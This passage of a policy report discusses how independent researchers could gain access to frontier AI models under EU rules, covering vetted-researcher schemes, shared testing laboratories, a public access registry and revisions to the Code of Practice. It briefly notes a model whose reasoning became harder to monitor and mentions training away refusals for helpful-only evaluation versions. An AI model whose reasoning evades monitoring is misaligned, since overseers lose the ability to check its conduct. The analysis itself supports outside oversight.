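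Even if the developer owned a designated service, it could argue that a helpful-only model is not "data", a word that neither the DSA nor its detailed rules define. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, found that platforms take it to mean only predefined sets of aggregated and anonymised figures. Anyone drafting a similar law for AI should therefore list what researchers can request, including helpful-only versions, chains of thought and older copies of a model.

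Under such a law, the team would apply to a regulator, which would order the developer to provide three weeks of access on its own servers. The team would pay its staff from a disclosed grant and publish the results after a short delay for repairs.

The strongest objection is delay. Under Article 40, nobody received data for almost seven months. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months. A team that applied on launch day might get its three weeks of access only after the developer had replaced the model. This would be less of a problem if the regulator approved teams in advance, checking their security and funding once a year, so that only the choice of model had to be settled after a launch. The law could also set a deadline for the developer's answer, with a fine for missing it.

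### Shared money and shared laboratories

A right of access has limited use for a team that cannot afford the computing or keep a dangerous model secure. Public or pooled funding could pay for both computing and security. The money might come from governments, charities or a levy on developers, and a separate board would choose the projects so that no developer paid its own evaluator. *Research Opportunities and Challenges* recommends funding independent infrastructure of this kind for research on online platforms, according to a summary in *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

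Third-party assessments would be inexpensive by the industry's standards. Twenty a year at AAL-1 would cost $6 million to $12 million at Brundage and colleagues' prices, or $600,000 to $1.2 million per developer if ten split the bill equally. At AAL-2, the total would be at least $20 million, twice the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

The money could also pay for a secure laboratory that many teams would take turns using. Brundage and colleagues note that regulators already operate test environments for food safety, medical devices and car emissions. In an AI laboratory, permanent staff could vet researchers, keep logs and dispose of dangerous transcripts, which a university biology department is not equipped to do. Teams would normally publish their findings, but the laboratory would remove anything that would help someone make a weapon.

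ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, have begun testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones (Stanciuc, 2026, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*). They don't need the developers' permission to test open-weight models, so this is the easiest way to examine a foreign company's models when the company is beyond the regulator's reach.

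The university team also depends on the developer's consent, because the developer in the example keeps its weights private. Until the developer agrees to connect its model, the laboratory can offer the team only a secure room and a computing budget. If the developer had published the weights, the team could load them onto the laboratory's computers, train away the refusals and spend three weeks with its own helpful-only version. It would not need the developer's consent, but people elsewhere with worse intentions could already have done the same thing.

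Developers would have reason to hesitate, because a laboratory that held several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies, and one breach could expose them all. The laboratory could reduce this risk by connecting to each company's servers instead of storing the weights. It could also run tests inside secure enclaves. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

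A shared laboratory would mostly replace existing spending, which weakens the objection to its cost. Each evaluator now negotiates its own contract, builds its own security and prepares its own test software for every developer. A shared laboratory would do these things once. Taxpayers could still fairly object to paying for safety tests that a trillion-dollar company could easily afford, which is a good argument for a levy on developers.

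### A public record of access

Outsiders seldom learn that a company has turned an evaluator away. One refusal became public in 2026. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but Anthropic did not have to explain either in a form comparable with other developers' explanations of their choices.

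Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy, a standard list of the steps in a model's life at which a company has to make a judgement that science alone cannot settle. Companies could decide as they liked at each step, but would record their decision and the principle behind it. The Office could then see which companies were consistent outliers and ask them why.

One of her examples concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a test of its dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. Another developer might count refusals as failures and report a score that makes its model look much safer. A reader who compared the two scores without knowing how each developer counted refusals would draw the wrong conclusion.

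In her second, less comfortable example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment. Better tests might measure the loss of monitorability more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much was acceptable.

Evaluators' access would fit well in such a list. For each model, a company could record who asked for access, which version they wanted, how long they were given, whether the company could veto publication, and the reason for any refusal. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar public tracker for audits, run by an oversight body, that would show each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. The AI Office could probably maintain a basic version of either with a few staff.

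A record would not in itself give anyone access. Developers that have not signed the Code could leave their pages blank, and signatories could fill theirs with phrases such as "security reasons". Standard categories would make evasion harder, and the record could accept entries from applicants. The university team could then list the date on which it asked for three weeks with a helpful-only model and state that it received no reply. The developer could respond, but could not keep the request secret. Some applicants would be unqualified, so the number of refusals alone would prove little, but a developer would find it hard to justify ten refusals to teams that the AI Office had already rated as qualified.

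Companies might also worry about revealing secrets. Publishing a test's length or an evaluator's name reveals very little, but a company might reasonably withhold the name of a government tester or the exact subject of a weapons test until the work is over.

### What the next review of the Code could change

The AI Office can update the EU Code before its next review, due by July 2027, in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, according to the European Commission. It can also issue guidance without changing the text, which would be enough for smaller matters, such as how many evaluators make an "adequate number".

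An update to the code does not automatically bind signatories, because the Commission will invite them to sign the new version. This limits how strict new requirements can be. If the new version required AAL-3 audits, several companies might decline to sign it, although the Act would still bind them.

Annual compliance reviews would be easy to add. The Code's third draft already recommended that companies assess whether they would keep to their frameworks, as Homewood and colleagues note. The reviews could also cover each company's record on access and count an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 as evidence of compliance. A bolder step would be for signatories to accept any research team that an outside body had vetted, instead of each setting its own criteria. This would bring the main benefit of Article 40 to AI models without waiting for legislation, though only at companies that agreed to it.

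The companies in the White House accord could adopt audits and compliance reviews even sooner, in the minimum standards due by 31 January 2027.

A revised Code would still not give the university team a claim against a developer that had not signed it. But if the Code required companies to admit vetted researchers, the developer would have to explain to the AI Office, in its gap analysis, how it managed without them. The EU would need a new law to give the team a right of its own.

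| Design | Who chooses the outsiders | Who pays | What they see | What is published | If the company refuses | Does the team get its three weeks? | New law or Code review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditors | The company | The company; someone else at AAL-3 | From several model versions to the whole company | A summary or redacted report | An adverse inference, if it has hired an auditor | Only as a subcontractor | A code could adopt it; new law to make it compulsory |
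| Compliance reviews | The company | The company | Mainly records and staff | Anything from an announcement to a summary | Nothing | No | A code could adopt it |
| Evaluators under Article 92 | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Up to everything employees can see | No right for experts to publish | A fine | Yes, if the Commission appoints it | Already law |
| EU teams inside laboratories (FAST) | Not settled, but EU experts | Not settled | Development and testing | Not settled | The team could slow or stop the model | No, unless it joins the EU team | New law, and probably US consent |
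| Vetted researchers | A regulator | The researchers' own funders | What the study needs | The results, as a condition of access | A fine | Yes, but perhaps too late | New law for non-signatories; a code could adopt a voluntary version |
| Shared funding and laboratories | An independent board | Governments, charities or a levy | Open models; closed ones by agreement | Findings, without dangerous details | Nothing | Only if the weights are public or the developer agrees | Neither for a voluntary fund; new law for a levy |
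| Public record of access | Nobody | The AI Office, at little cost | Does not apply | Requests, terms and refusals | The refusal becomes public | No, but others learn that it asked | A code could adopt it; new law to bind non-signatories |
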